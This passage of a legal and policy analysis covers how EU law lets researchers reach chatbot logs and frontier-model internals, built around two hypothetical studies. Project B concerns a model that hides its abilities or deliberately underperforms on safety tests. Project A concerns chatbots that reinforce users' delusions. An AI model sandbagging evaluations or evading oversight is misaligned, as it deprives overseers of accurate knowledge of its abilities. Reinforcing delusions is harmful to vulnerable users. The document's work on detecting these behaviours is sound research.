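X's case went furthest. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it 120 million euros for several breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. X's terms of service had prohibited eligible researchers from collecting this data themselves, for example with automated tools. The fine shows that the Commission will punish a company for obstructing research, but it came 17 months after the preliminary findings, and the Act sets no deadline for such proceedings. The data-access breach also fell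 under paragraph 12, which covers public data, so the fine does not show how the Commission would respond if a company refused a coordinator's request for private data.

OpenAI would risk a fine of up to 6 per cent of its global annual revenue if it ignored its duties. This threat may do little to help an individual team, though. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission looks for signs of a systematic breach and does not give opinions on single cases about public data.

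Researchers can also go to court for data. Before the federal election of February 2025, a German court ordered X to share public data with researchers. X challenged the order, so it does not by itself establish that researchers can rely on national courts. Lawsuits also take money and time, and data that arrives after the vote may be of no use to election researchers.

### Obstacles from the pilot programme

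Pierri and colleagues took part in an 18-month pilot programme, supported by the European Research Council, that brought researchers together with Commission officials and national coordinators. They also attended a roundtable with major platforms. Their article is a commentary on these experiences and contains no counts of requests or measurements of delays, so it is better evidence of the kinds of obstacles than of how common each one is.

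Several platforms were reluctant to share data directly, and one suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the company test them. Pierri and colleagues distrust this arrangement because of an earlier collaboration between Meta and about two dozen prominent researchers. A later independent study found that the resulting research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms for the 2020 US presidential election, and the research did not reveal this. A chatbot developer could create the same problem by changing a model's hidden instructions during a study. For Project A, a log of such changes would be as important as the conversations.

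Researchers also don't know what data a company has, and universities' small legal teams face much larger corporate ones. Some platforms hinted at legal action against researchers and non-profits. Even well-meaning coordinators and university data protection officers can add to the difficulty, because they tend to worry about legal liability while researchers worry about method. Pierri and colleagues expect this to produce misunderstandings and unnecessary restrictions, especially in the first applications. Requests for chat logs may be particularly prone to these problems, since the officers will have few similar cases to consult.

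Researchers often need access to data before they can win a grant, but without a grant they may lack the time and legal support to apply for access. The rules reduce this problem slightly by letting applicants list funding that is still under evaluation. Pierri and colleagues recommend dedicated funding, training for coordinators and data protection officers, and standard agreements for common types of data. For ChatGPT, a standard agreement for chat logs would be a good start. The first team could negotiate the terms with the Irish coordinator, and later teams could reuse them and spend their grants on research rather than legal fees.

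## Whom does the AI Act let inside a frontier model?

The AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a running model and to appoint outside experts to test it. However, the Commission decides what to investigate and whom to appoint, and the Act has no procedure for a researcher to request access for her own study. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, by contrast, researchers can choose their own question, but they cannot make a developer run its model on new prompts.

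Some researchers may gain access through the developers instead. Most of the largest developers have signed a voluntary code of practice under which outside evaluators test their most capable models, but the developers choose those evaluators.

### Documents first, then tests

An information request is the mildest of the European Commission's formal powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation the Act requires developers to draw up, along with any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends a request.

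If a developer has tested whether its models deliberately do badly on safety tests, the Commission could request the results under Article 91. They would be very useful to the team behind Project B, which studies whether a model conceals what it knows, but Article 91 gives a university no right to see them.

The AI Office can also test a model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act lists two grounds for such an evaluation. The Office may check whether a developer complies with the Act if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, as the Act defines them, without requesting documents first. In both cases it must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

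A developer that ignores an information request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its global annual turnover, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. The article says the AI Office also supervises AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can interview people and inspect the provider's premises. ChatGPT appears to fall within this power, so the Office could investigate chatbots that reinforce delusions, which is the harm Project A studies. But it would do so as a regulator, and the university team would not take part.

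### The scientific panel

Academics come closest to these powers through the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Most of them work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as their chair.

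Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information that members gathered on their own initiative. The Commission may then request information and test the model, but it does not have to.

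*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how much support each step requires. The numbers in the table are for a full panel of 60.

| Step | Support needed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing with outside stakeholders | 3 members, after which the chair may ask for one | The panel's secretariat organises the hearing and publishes who took part and what they concluded |
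| Request that the Commission obtain information from a developer | 20 members | The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving the complete request |
| Qualified alert | 31 members | The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving the complete alert whether to act |

Even when an information request succeeds, only the rapporteur, who is the panel member in charge of the task, and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see the developer's documents, and only for a limited time. To justify the request, the rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do its work without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. She must also declare that she will use the documents only for the stated purpose, so she cannot reuse them in a paper of her own.

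A hearing is much easier to arrange, and the Project B team could contribute to one without joining the panel. The team could present experiments on models with public weights and explain why it suspects similar concealment in closed models. If 31 panel members found this convincing, their alert might lead the AI Office to evaluate a closed model, though the team might never be allowed to see the evaluation.

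On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on related problems: incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

### How independent must panel members be?

Article 68 requires panel members to have expertise in AI and to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the implementing regulation, they may not work for or have a contract with a provider during their two-year term if this could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the Commission publishes these declarations. Members may not take instructions from anyone.

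A literal reading of these rules would exclude many academics. Under the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*, a provider can be a public body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A university that built a chatbot for its students could therefore be a provider, which would make its professors employees of a provider. Since most panel members are academics, the Commission evidently does not apply the rules so strictly. It probably relies on the condition that a relationship disqualifies an expert only if it could affect their independence.

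Nationality also limits who can join. The Commission must appoint at least one expert from each EU or other European Economic Area country if a suitable person applies, and no more than three from any of them. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. A well-qualified researcher could be refused a seat because three people from her country are already members, although she would go on a reserve list.

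### What can the Commission demand in an evaluation?

Article 92 mentions only access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). To obtain access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. Under Article 2(2), it can demand:

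- access through programming interfaces;
- internal access;
- the source code;
- the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction with the model.

The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, and more if the evaluation requires it. The last item on the list closely matches the final step of Project B, altering the model's activations. The regulation does not define "system state", but activations are a natural example, since the model produces them while it answers. AL3, the highest of the three Access Levels, would give this kind of access.

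The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand the weights if an interface to the running model were enough. A developer might also argue that the regulation goes further than Article 92, which does not mention weights. This argument seems weak for activations, because a tool for reading them is plainly a "technical means". It would be stronger against a demand for a copy of the weights, but the regulation refers to access and does not expressly require developers to provide one.

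The decision may also set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of the access. Without them, a developer obliged to give access could obstruct a study by making the connection slow. Suppose Project B needs answers of about 500 tokens each to 100,000 prompts, or 50 million tokens in total. This would take about six days at 100 tokens per second, but nearly four months at 5 tokens per second, by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

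Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's use of the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This would be especially valuable for research on concealment. A developer that could read the test prompts might train its next model to pass them, either deliberately or because the prompts ended up in its training data.

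### Choosing the experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can select them in three ways:

- through a public call for expressions of interest, from which it may also draw up a standing list for later evaluations;
- directly from the scientific panel;
- through a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

A university researcher can respond to a call, which is the closest the Act comes to letting her apply for access. But she would be applying to do a task that the Commission defines. If the Commission wanted to know whether a model helps people attack power grids, she could not also use her access to run Project B.

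When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources. It must also consider contracts with the developer under evaluation, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. For example, a researcher who pays for an ordinary chatbot subscription has a contract with the developer but is not excluded automatically, though a large research grant from the same company would be much harder to excuse.

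Another factor is whether the Commission has appointed an expert before, which may favour newcomers. The regulation gives no reason for this, but an expert who gets most of her income from the Commission might be reluctant to report that its suspicions were unfounded.

The developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, if a change in her circumstances casts serious doubt on her independence, or if she fails to protect confidential information. Before appointing her, the Commission must check whether she has, or has access to, information security protocols. A small university group may find this condition harder to meet than the scientific ones.

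### Can an expert publish what she finds?

An expert probably cannot publish findings that rely on confidential information unless the Commission agrees. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. The Act's Recital 167 lists the interests this protects, including trade secrets, intellectual property, public security and the integrity of legal proceedings. Regulation 2026/1755 requires appointed experts to commit to this confidentiality and to comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, whose duty of professional secrecy continues after an official's duties end.

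Neither the Act nor the regulation imposes a total ban on publication by experts. An expert who developed a better probe during an evaluation could presumably test it on a public model and describe the method, provided the description revealed nothing confidential about the closed one. But the main result of Project B would be whether a particular closed model hides its abilities, and the developer could claim that this was a trade secret. The claim would be plausible for the prompts and internal patterns that expose a weakness, since competitors or attackers could use them, but less plausible for a one-sentence conclusion. While the investigation continued, the Commission could also object that publication would harm its proceedings.

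Article 78 makes an exception for some disclosures that the EU's trade secrets directive permits, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, but this exception is a poor basis for planning a study.

Even if the expert could publish her conclusions, other scientists might be unable to check them. Article 78(2), which also applies to appointed experts, requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If the Commission opens proceedings against the developer, the developer and any outside lawyers and technical experts it engages can see the file. They may use documents from it only for those proceedings and related ones. The regulation does not give other researchers access to the file.

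These rules make sense for a regulator, because developers would resist handing over their models' weights if experts could write freely about them. But they make an appointment much less attractive to academics whose careers depend on publications. Panel members are slightly better off, because the secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations unless doing so would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

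### Evaluators chosen by developers

Developers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the chapter must ensure that qualified independent external evaluators assess these models for systemic risk.

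The developers promise these evaluators adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's examples of such access include activations, gradients, chains of thought, logits (the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each token), and the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures. This would cover most of what Project B needs. However, what counts as adequate depends on the test, so a developer could argue that an evaluator who studies chemical weapons does not need to see activations.

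A developer does not need external evaluators if it has shown that the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The first exception applies to each risk separately. If a new model writes better malware than its predecessor but is no more capable in biology, the developer might skip the external evaluation for biological weapons but not the one for cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets fairly generous conditions for a reference model. It must have either completed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. An older model can therefore qualify without that assessment if it meets the other conditions, such as the developer knowing enough about its design and capabilities.

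The chapter defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. Most university groups should qualify, but a lab that receives half its budget from the developer probably would not.

The choice of subject matters too. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider:

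- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Project B fits the second of these very well. The chapter lists deception as a possible source of loss of control, and its definition of deception includes a model's detecting a test and deliberately underperforming on it. It also treats the use of techniques that counter a model's ability to evade oversight as a sign of a sound evaluation. A developer that takes the code seriously therefore has a good reason to engage a team like Project B's.

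Project A fits less well. A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions is not strategically targeting a large population, so the harm may not count as manipulation. The chapter does list public mental health among the examples developers should draw on when they look for further risks. But even if a developer identified this risk, external evaluators would get access to the model, not to a million users' conversations.

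Measure 3.5 of the same chapter comes closer to an application procedure. After a release, signatories give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also publish criteria for assessing applications, so a university team can apply without an invitation. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish findings and follow certain rules, including a disclosure procedure that can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms leave evaluators much freer to publish than an appointment by the Commission would. But the developer still selects the evaluators and can offer access through an interface, so a team could test how the model behaves but could not count on seeing its activations.

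### Who has signed?

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, and X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the promises to evaluators.

Meta must still obey the AI Act, and the Commission can request its documents and evaluate its models. The AI Office regards external evaluators as a key part of the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b), so Meta may have to explain how it achieves the same result without them. But an academic who wants to test a Meta model cannot rely on the code's commitments.

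### Access before and after August 2026

In May 2026, the Commission could do little to gain access to frontier models because its enforcement powers would not take effect until August. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model, but the Commission's spokesperson said it was too early to speculate about access and would not say whether the Commission had asked for it. At that time, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only public body to have tested Mythos directly.

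In May, EU regulators depended on companies to volunteer access, as The Decoder concluded. The Commission can now adopt a binding access decision and fine a developer that refuses. The spokesperson named the EU's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office and the Commission department to which the Office belongs as possible recipients of OpenAI's model, but did not mention universities. He gave no specific answer when a journalist asked how the Commission would keep the model secure.

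The AI Office first used its formal powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent two sets of information requests. The first set, according to Mondaq, covered the safety and security of models, how developers monitor them after release, and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

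The first set could help academics indirectly. If the answers show that developers give evaluators too little time or access, the Office can press for more, which would benefit university teams that work as evaluators. The second set could produce something every researcher can use without permission, because the Act requires developers to publish the summaries. But a summary of training content would do little for Project B.

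Neither set opened a model to outside experts. Mondaq describes an evaluation under Article 92 as a possible next step if the information proves insufficient. The Office may then need outside help, because its AI safety team has only 38 people, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office as a whole, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

Researchers have few ways to get the AI Office to act. Businesses that build a developer's model into their own systems can submit complaints, and the Commission must hear a complainant's views before closing proceedings that the complaint started. A university that built a tutoring tool on such a model might qualify to complain, but it still would not receive any of the developer's data.

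### Which evaluators will count as qualified?

The code leaves open what makes an external evaluator "qualified", and the AI Office is working on an answer. In June 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on the question. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for experience in high-quality evaluations, including white-box tests, or a strong record of publications on evaluation policy. Experts from 19 organisations attended the workshop on 15 July.

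The Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, participants responded positively but raised concerns and asked the Office to clarify how it would score financial and management independence. The Office describes its position as provisional. The system concerns evaluators developers engage, and the June call expressly excluded the scientific panel and the experts the Commission appoints.

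A scoring system could help academics who have a good record but no contacts at a developer. If the Office gave the Project B team a high score, a developer would find it harder to dismiss the team as unqualified. But the criteria could favour established testing organisations, because researchers cannot easily gain experience with closed models without access to them. Crediting white-box work on models with public weights would reduce this problem.

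If the criteria were so strict that only five organisations in the world qualified, and all of them were busy, developers could more easily claim the exception for cases in which they cannot find an evaluator. The Office therefore has a reason to set criteria that good university groups can meet, as long as those groups can protect the information they receive.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

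The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work with a developer over an extended period and have access similar to an employee's, including to internal models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November announced that the Office will hold an online workshop on the subject in January 2027.

The call includes questions about what evaluators should be able to see, how long they should stay, and who should settle disputes if they want to widen their investigation. Its examples of what they might see include training data, incident records, monitoring systems, models that the developer uses only internally, and logs of that internal use. Such an arrangement would suit Project B, because its team could read the activations in one experiment, discuss an odd result with the engineers who trained the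 model, and design the next experiment accordingly. Logs of internal use would be less useful to Project A, which needs conversations with the public.

Few academics can leave their teaching for a six-month stay, and evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for that long may become reluctant to criticise them. The call mentions rotation of individual evaluators and cooling-off periods as possible safeguards.

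The Office also wants proposals on which findings evaluators could publish, on what grounds a developer could redact or delay a report, and whether the report should say if redactions affect its conclusions. Publication terms will matter more to universities than to commercial testing firms, which can support themselves through contracts that keep results secret.

The workshop only gathers expert opinion, so none of this would oblige a developer to accept embedded evaluators. The Office particularly welcomes proposals from people who have carried out embedded evaluations, plan to do so soon, or have published ideas about them, so an academic who has never been inside a developer can still take part. The Project B team could propose, for example, that evaluators be allowed to run their own prompts, alter activations and publish a negative result after a fixed delay.

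## How would the permitted purpose be defined?

Under any law that opens a developer's data to researchers, someone must decide what they may do with it. Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act must study systemic risk in that Act's sense, data altruism organisations must keep to the objectives their donors allowed, and experts appointed under the AI Act carry out a task the Commission sets. A purpose defined too loosely could let a rival company copy a model in the name of safety, while one defined too tightly may prevent a university from checking its own results. The EU's most general rules on permitted purposes are in the GDPR, but they cover only personal data.

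### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule, in Article 5(1)(b), lets organisations collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids them to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. This rule could have blocked Project A, the study of how often a chatbot reinforces delusions, because developers collect conversations mainly to provide the chatbot.

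The same article helps the team by presuming that later use for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose if the organisation adopts the safeguards that Article 89 requires. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains this presumption in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). If a developer gives logs to a university for the university's own research, neither has to test whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The guidelines are a draft, and public consultation on them ran until 25 June 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026).

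For most other new purposes, the organisation must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), unless the person consents to the new purpose or a law authorises it. The test has five main factors:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive;
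- the possible consequences for those people;
- the safeguards, such as encryption.

Suppose the Project A team finishes its study and wants to use the logs to train a counselling chatbot for sale. This is product development, so the presumption no longer applies. The link to the original study is weak, the users confided in a different service, and the logs contain health information. The new chatbot might also repeat something a user wrote. Removing names would help with that risk but not with the other problems, so the plan would probably fail the test.

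Article 89 applies to all research on personal data, whatever its legal basis. Researchers must use anonymous data if it is good enough for the study, and otherwise pseudonymised data where possible. The EDPB also lists safeguards that concern the purpose. For example, a contract can limit what the recipient does with the data later, an oversight board can review new projects, and the researchers can guarantee not to use their results to influence or affect the people they study.

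### Who needs which legal basis?

Even if the purpose is compatible, the developer and the university each need a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR for the sharing to be lawful. For health information and other sensitive data, each also needs an exception under Article 9.

| | Developer that shares logs voluntarily | University that receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Ground under Article 6 | Usually legitimate interest | A task in the public interest, if EU or national law provides for it; otherwise consent or, for a private institution, legitimate interest |
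| Exception under Article 9 | Explicit consent, or a law on research that covers the disclosure | Explicit consent, or a law on research that covers the study |

The developer may originally have processed the chats because it needed them to fulfil its contract with the user. It does not need to share them with a university to do that, so it would have to rely on its own or the university's legitimate interest in the research, and weigh that interest against the users' rights. The EDPB gives scientific research significant weight in this balance, but also says organisations should consider what users could reasonably expect. Someone who tells a chatbot about coded messages from a neighbour may not expect academics to read the conversation. Safeguards count in the developer's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, as an unconditional right to object would.

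Article 9 is the harder requirement. A developer cannot realistically obtain explicit consent from the people who wrote a million conversations. National research laws may provide an exception, and the EDPB lists examples from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany and elsewhere, though it has not reviewed them. Section 27(1) of the German Federal Data Protection Act allows research on sensitive data without consent if the research needs the data and the interest in it substantially outweighs the individual's. But the developer must show that such a law covers its own disclosure as well as the university's study. If it can't, voluntary sharing may be unlawful. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act solves much of this problem by placing the company under a legal duty to share.

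Another exception covers sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public". Private chats clearly do not qualify. A user who publishes a chat on a personal blog has probably made it public, but one who creates a link to send to a friend may not have meant anyone else to see it.

### What counts as scientific research?

Because the presumption applies only to research, companies have a reason to call other activities research. A developer that wanted to reuse old chats to make its product more engaging could avoid the compatibility test that way. The GDPR's recital 159 interprets scientific research broadly and includes privately funded research and technological development. The EDPB adds that organisations must not stretch the term beyond its common meaning, and proposes six factors:

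- a methodical and systematic approach;
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field;
- results that others can verify, and that the researchers share;
- autonomy, independence and suitable qualifications;
- the aim of contributing to society's knowledge and well-being;
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways.

An activity that meets all six factors is presumed to be research. If it meets fewer, the organisation must justify calling it research, which is easier the more factors the activity meets.

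Companies can qualify even if they also seek profit. In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university. The researchers choose their own methods, the university's ethics board reviews the project, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research even if the start-up later uses the results commercially. In another example, a retailer analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing. This is not research, because the retailer shares the results with nobody and adds nothing to scientific knowledge.

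A developer's internal safety team falls somewhere between these examples. It may have excellent scientists and methods, but the EDPB's idea of independence includes the freedom to choose research questions and publish results. If the company's lawyers can suppress an embarrassing paper, the team has a weaker claim to the presumption. The same applies to a university whose contract lets the developer veto publication. The EDPB accepts limits that protect trade secrets, so the contract could let the developer remove such secrets from a paper without letting it block the whole paper.

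### What the Council would change

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. According to Muldowney and O'Hara's *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package*, it would also confirm that research is automatically a compatible purpose and can be a legitimate interest, and would relax some duties to inform the people concerned.

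The Council's first draft dropped the definition. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this and counted the definition among the amendments that would have affected core structural elements of the GDPR. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) nevertheless argued that rejecting the whole proposal would be safest.

The second draft, in April, introduced a different definition at the request of several member states. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note on that draft, describes the definition as based on principles that largely match the EDPB's factors. These principles are independence, contribution to the public interest and well-being, development of knowledge, systematic and ethical methods, and transparent, verifiable results. The draft also stated that research needs no separate compatibility test.

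Under the recitals of the June draft, private entities may conduct or commission research, including in industry, and apply the results commercially, but the researchers must work independently and free from undue pressure. The organisation that uses the data assesses case by case whether its work meets the definition, and must be able to justify its assessment. According to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the industry association AAVIT, the Council of the European Union did not adopt this draft in June because a group of member states led by Germany asked for more time.

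SCL reports that the Council's position, agreed on 21 October, keeps a definition based on principles and adds targeted exemptions from some GDPR obligations for research. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* describes the research changes the same way. The wording may differ from the June draft, and none of it is law yet.

EDRi criticised the Commission's definition, and the later one is much closer to the EDPB's guidance. But in the June recitals, publication was only one possible form of transparency. The EDPB is stricter on this factor, as it expects researchers to share their results now or in the future. If the final law followed the June wording, a developer could more easily claim that unpublished product studies are research, though it would still have to substantiate that claim.

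Another change might make the research label less important to AI companies. The April draft removed a proposed article on legitimate interest in AI development on the grounds that it added no legal certainty. The October text contains a similar provision, Article 88bis, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The Paypers piece also reports objections from the privacy organisation noyb, which argues that the provision would presume an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI and would legalise processing because of the technology involved, whatever its purpose. Rudl (2026) describes the provision more cautiously in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, saying that companies could train AI on personal data if this was in their legitimate interest, and that people could object.

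If noyb's reading is right, a developer could train its next model on old chats without having to claim that the training was research, while a university studying the same chats for signs of harm would still have to show that its project was scientific.

### Purposes for weights and activations

Project B tests whether a model conceals what it knows. The GDPR does not limit what the project may do with activations recorded from prompts the team wrote itself, provided they contain no personal data. It does not usually limit the use of weights either, except where a model has memorised personal data, which the Council's June draft acknowledges is possible. Where the GDPR sets no limit, a contract, a permit or a statute must define the purpose.

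A contract is the quickest way to define the purpose, but the developer can insist on a narrow one or refuse to sign. Normally, only the parties can enforce the contract. With a permit, a public authority approves the purpose for one project, so the developer can't change it halfway through. A statute can apply the same list of purposes to every developer and researcher, but lawmakers must choose words that still make sense after the technology changes.

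These instruments can work together, as they do in the Digital Services Act. Article 40 sets the general purpose, and the national regulator then specifies the data and terms of access for each project. EU health law has a more detailed version of the same arrangement.

### The model of the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation 2025/327, will require hospitals and other health data holders to make data available for purposes beyond the patient's own care. Article 53 contains a closed list of these purposes:

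- public and occupational health, including patient safety;
- policymaking and regulation in the health sector;
- health statistics;
- vocational and higher education in health or care;
- scientific research related to health or care, including product development and the training and testing of algorithms;
- improving treatment and the delivery of care.

Only public bodies and EU institutions, or others acting for them, can rely on the first three purposes. Article 54 prohibits anyone from using the data for advertising or to make decisions that harm people, such as charging them more for insurance. It also prohibits using the data to develop harmful products, such as weapons or services designed to be addictive, or for activities that conflict with ethical rules in national law.

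A researcher who wants data about individual patients must obtain a permit from a national health data access body. She explains her purpose and why she needs the data. The body has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more. The permit describes the purpose in detail and lasts up to ten years, with one possible extension. She may process the data only for that purpose and must publish her results within 18 months of finishing. If she breaks the rules, the body can revoke the permit and exclude her from the system for up to five years.

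These rules apply from 26 March 2029, and from 26 March 2031 for some kinds of data, such as genetic data. They will probably not help Project A obtain its logs. A study of delusions would fit the list of purposes, but a general chatbot is not a health service, so its developer would not normally be a health data holder.

"Scientific research related to health or care" is a very broad phrase, but it works because the permit narrows it for each project and the prohibitions apply however generously the phrase is read. A law on frontier model data could therefore use a phrase as broad as "research on the safety of AI models", as long as each researcher also had to state a specific purpose.

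### A purpose clause for Project A

On its own, "AI safety research" is too broad a purpose for Project A. The EDPB does not accept "scientific research" as a sufficient purpose for consent, but it accepts an area such as cancer research if additional safeguards make up for the lack of detail. A purpose should be specific enough for the organisation to work out which data it needs, and for the people concerned to understand what will happen to their data. "AI safety research" is too vague for either, because it could cover anything from delusions to bioweapons. Nobody could tell from it whether the team needed users' locations or payment records.

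The clause "Measure rate R in dataset D" has the opposite problem. Suppose D is a sample of one million conversations and R is the share that the team's software flags as harmful. The sample contains 100 truly harmful conversations, and the software flags 90 of them, along with 900 harmless ones in which users were writing fiction. The team would report 990 cases, about ten times the true number. To correct this, the team would have to study how fiction differs from delusion and change its definition of R, which the clause arguably does not allow.

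A better clause could read:

> The university may use the conversation logs to study how the chatbot responds to users who express delusional beliefs. This includes measuring how often the chatbot reinforces those beliefs, finding out which features of the model, its safeguards and the conversation affect this, and tracking how users' beliefs change over time. The university may carry out any analysis necessary to check these findings. It may not identify or contact users, make decisions about them, or use the logs to develop a chatbot.

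The table compares the three versions.

| What the team wants to do | "AI safety research" | "Measure rate R in dataset D" | Proposed clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct software that mistakes fiction for delusion | Allowed | Doubtful | Allowed |
| Find out whether a new model version made the harm more common | Allowed | Doubtful | Allowed |
| Study the chatbot's advice on extreme diets | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
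| Train a safer chatbot on the logs | Arguably allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The clause also helps to decide which data the team needs. For example, it justifies a stable code for each user but not payment records. The word "delusional" is a weak point, because a user who believes in a popular conspiracy theory may be wrong without being ill. An annex could contain the team's working definition, which the team could refine after telling the developer, as long as the definition stayed within the subject of the clause.

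### A purpose clause for Project B

For Project B, the purpose must also cover what the team does to the model:

> The university may run its own prompts on the model versions listed in the annex, and record and alter their internal activations. It may do this to study whether and when the models conceal information or abilities, and how reliably researchers can detect and prevent this. It may measure a concealed ability only as far as necessary to demonstrate the concealment. It may train classifiers for the study, but may not use activations or outputs to develop a general-purpose model or to reconstruct the weights.

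The team's probe is a classifier meant to detect concealment. If it reacts to the wording of the prompts, the team can write new prompts and try again, because the clause covers reliability. The team needs a new permission to study whether the model flatters users, because a flattering answer does not necessarily conceal anything.

The third sentence matters if the model hides a dangerous skill. To show that a model deliberately fails a biology test, the team must compare the model's scores before and after altering its activations, but the team does not need the model to write a complete protocol for making a toxin. Without this limit, the team could claim that every further demonstration of the skill was part of the study.

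The annex should cover later versions of the model too. Otherwise the developer could release a small update during the study and argue that the permission had ended.

### Rival models and better models

Both clauses prohibit the team from developing a competing model, which is probably the misuse that developers fear most. A common way to copy a model's abilities is distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the answers of an existing one. If the team can see the probability *p*(*v*) that the existing model gives to every possible next token *v*, it can train the new model's probabilities *q*(*v*) to match by minimising

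*L* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

Full probabilities are more useful for copying a model than ordinary answers, because they also show how likely each alternative was. A safety study that records probabilities for millions of tokens therefore produces data that a rival could use to train its own model.

A ban on training any model would be too strict, however. Project A needs software to sort its conversations, and Project B's probe is a small model trained on activations. The clauses therefore ban training chatbots and general-purpose models but allow training classifiers for the study. A harder case is a team that wants to train a small public model to imitate the closed model's concealment so that other researchers can study it. This has scientific value but is also a form of distillation, so the team should need separate permission.

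Some safety work also improves what a model can do. Suppose Project B discovers that altering certain activations stops the model from hiding answers and also raises its score on ordinary questions from 70 to 75 per cent. The developer, or a competitor that reads the paper, could use the method to build a better product.

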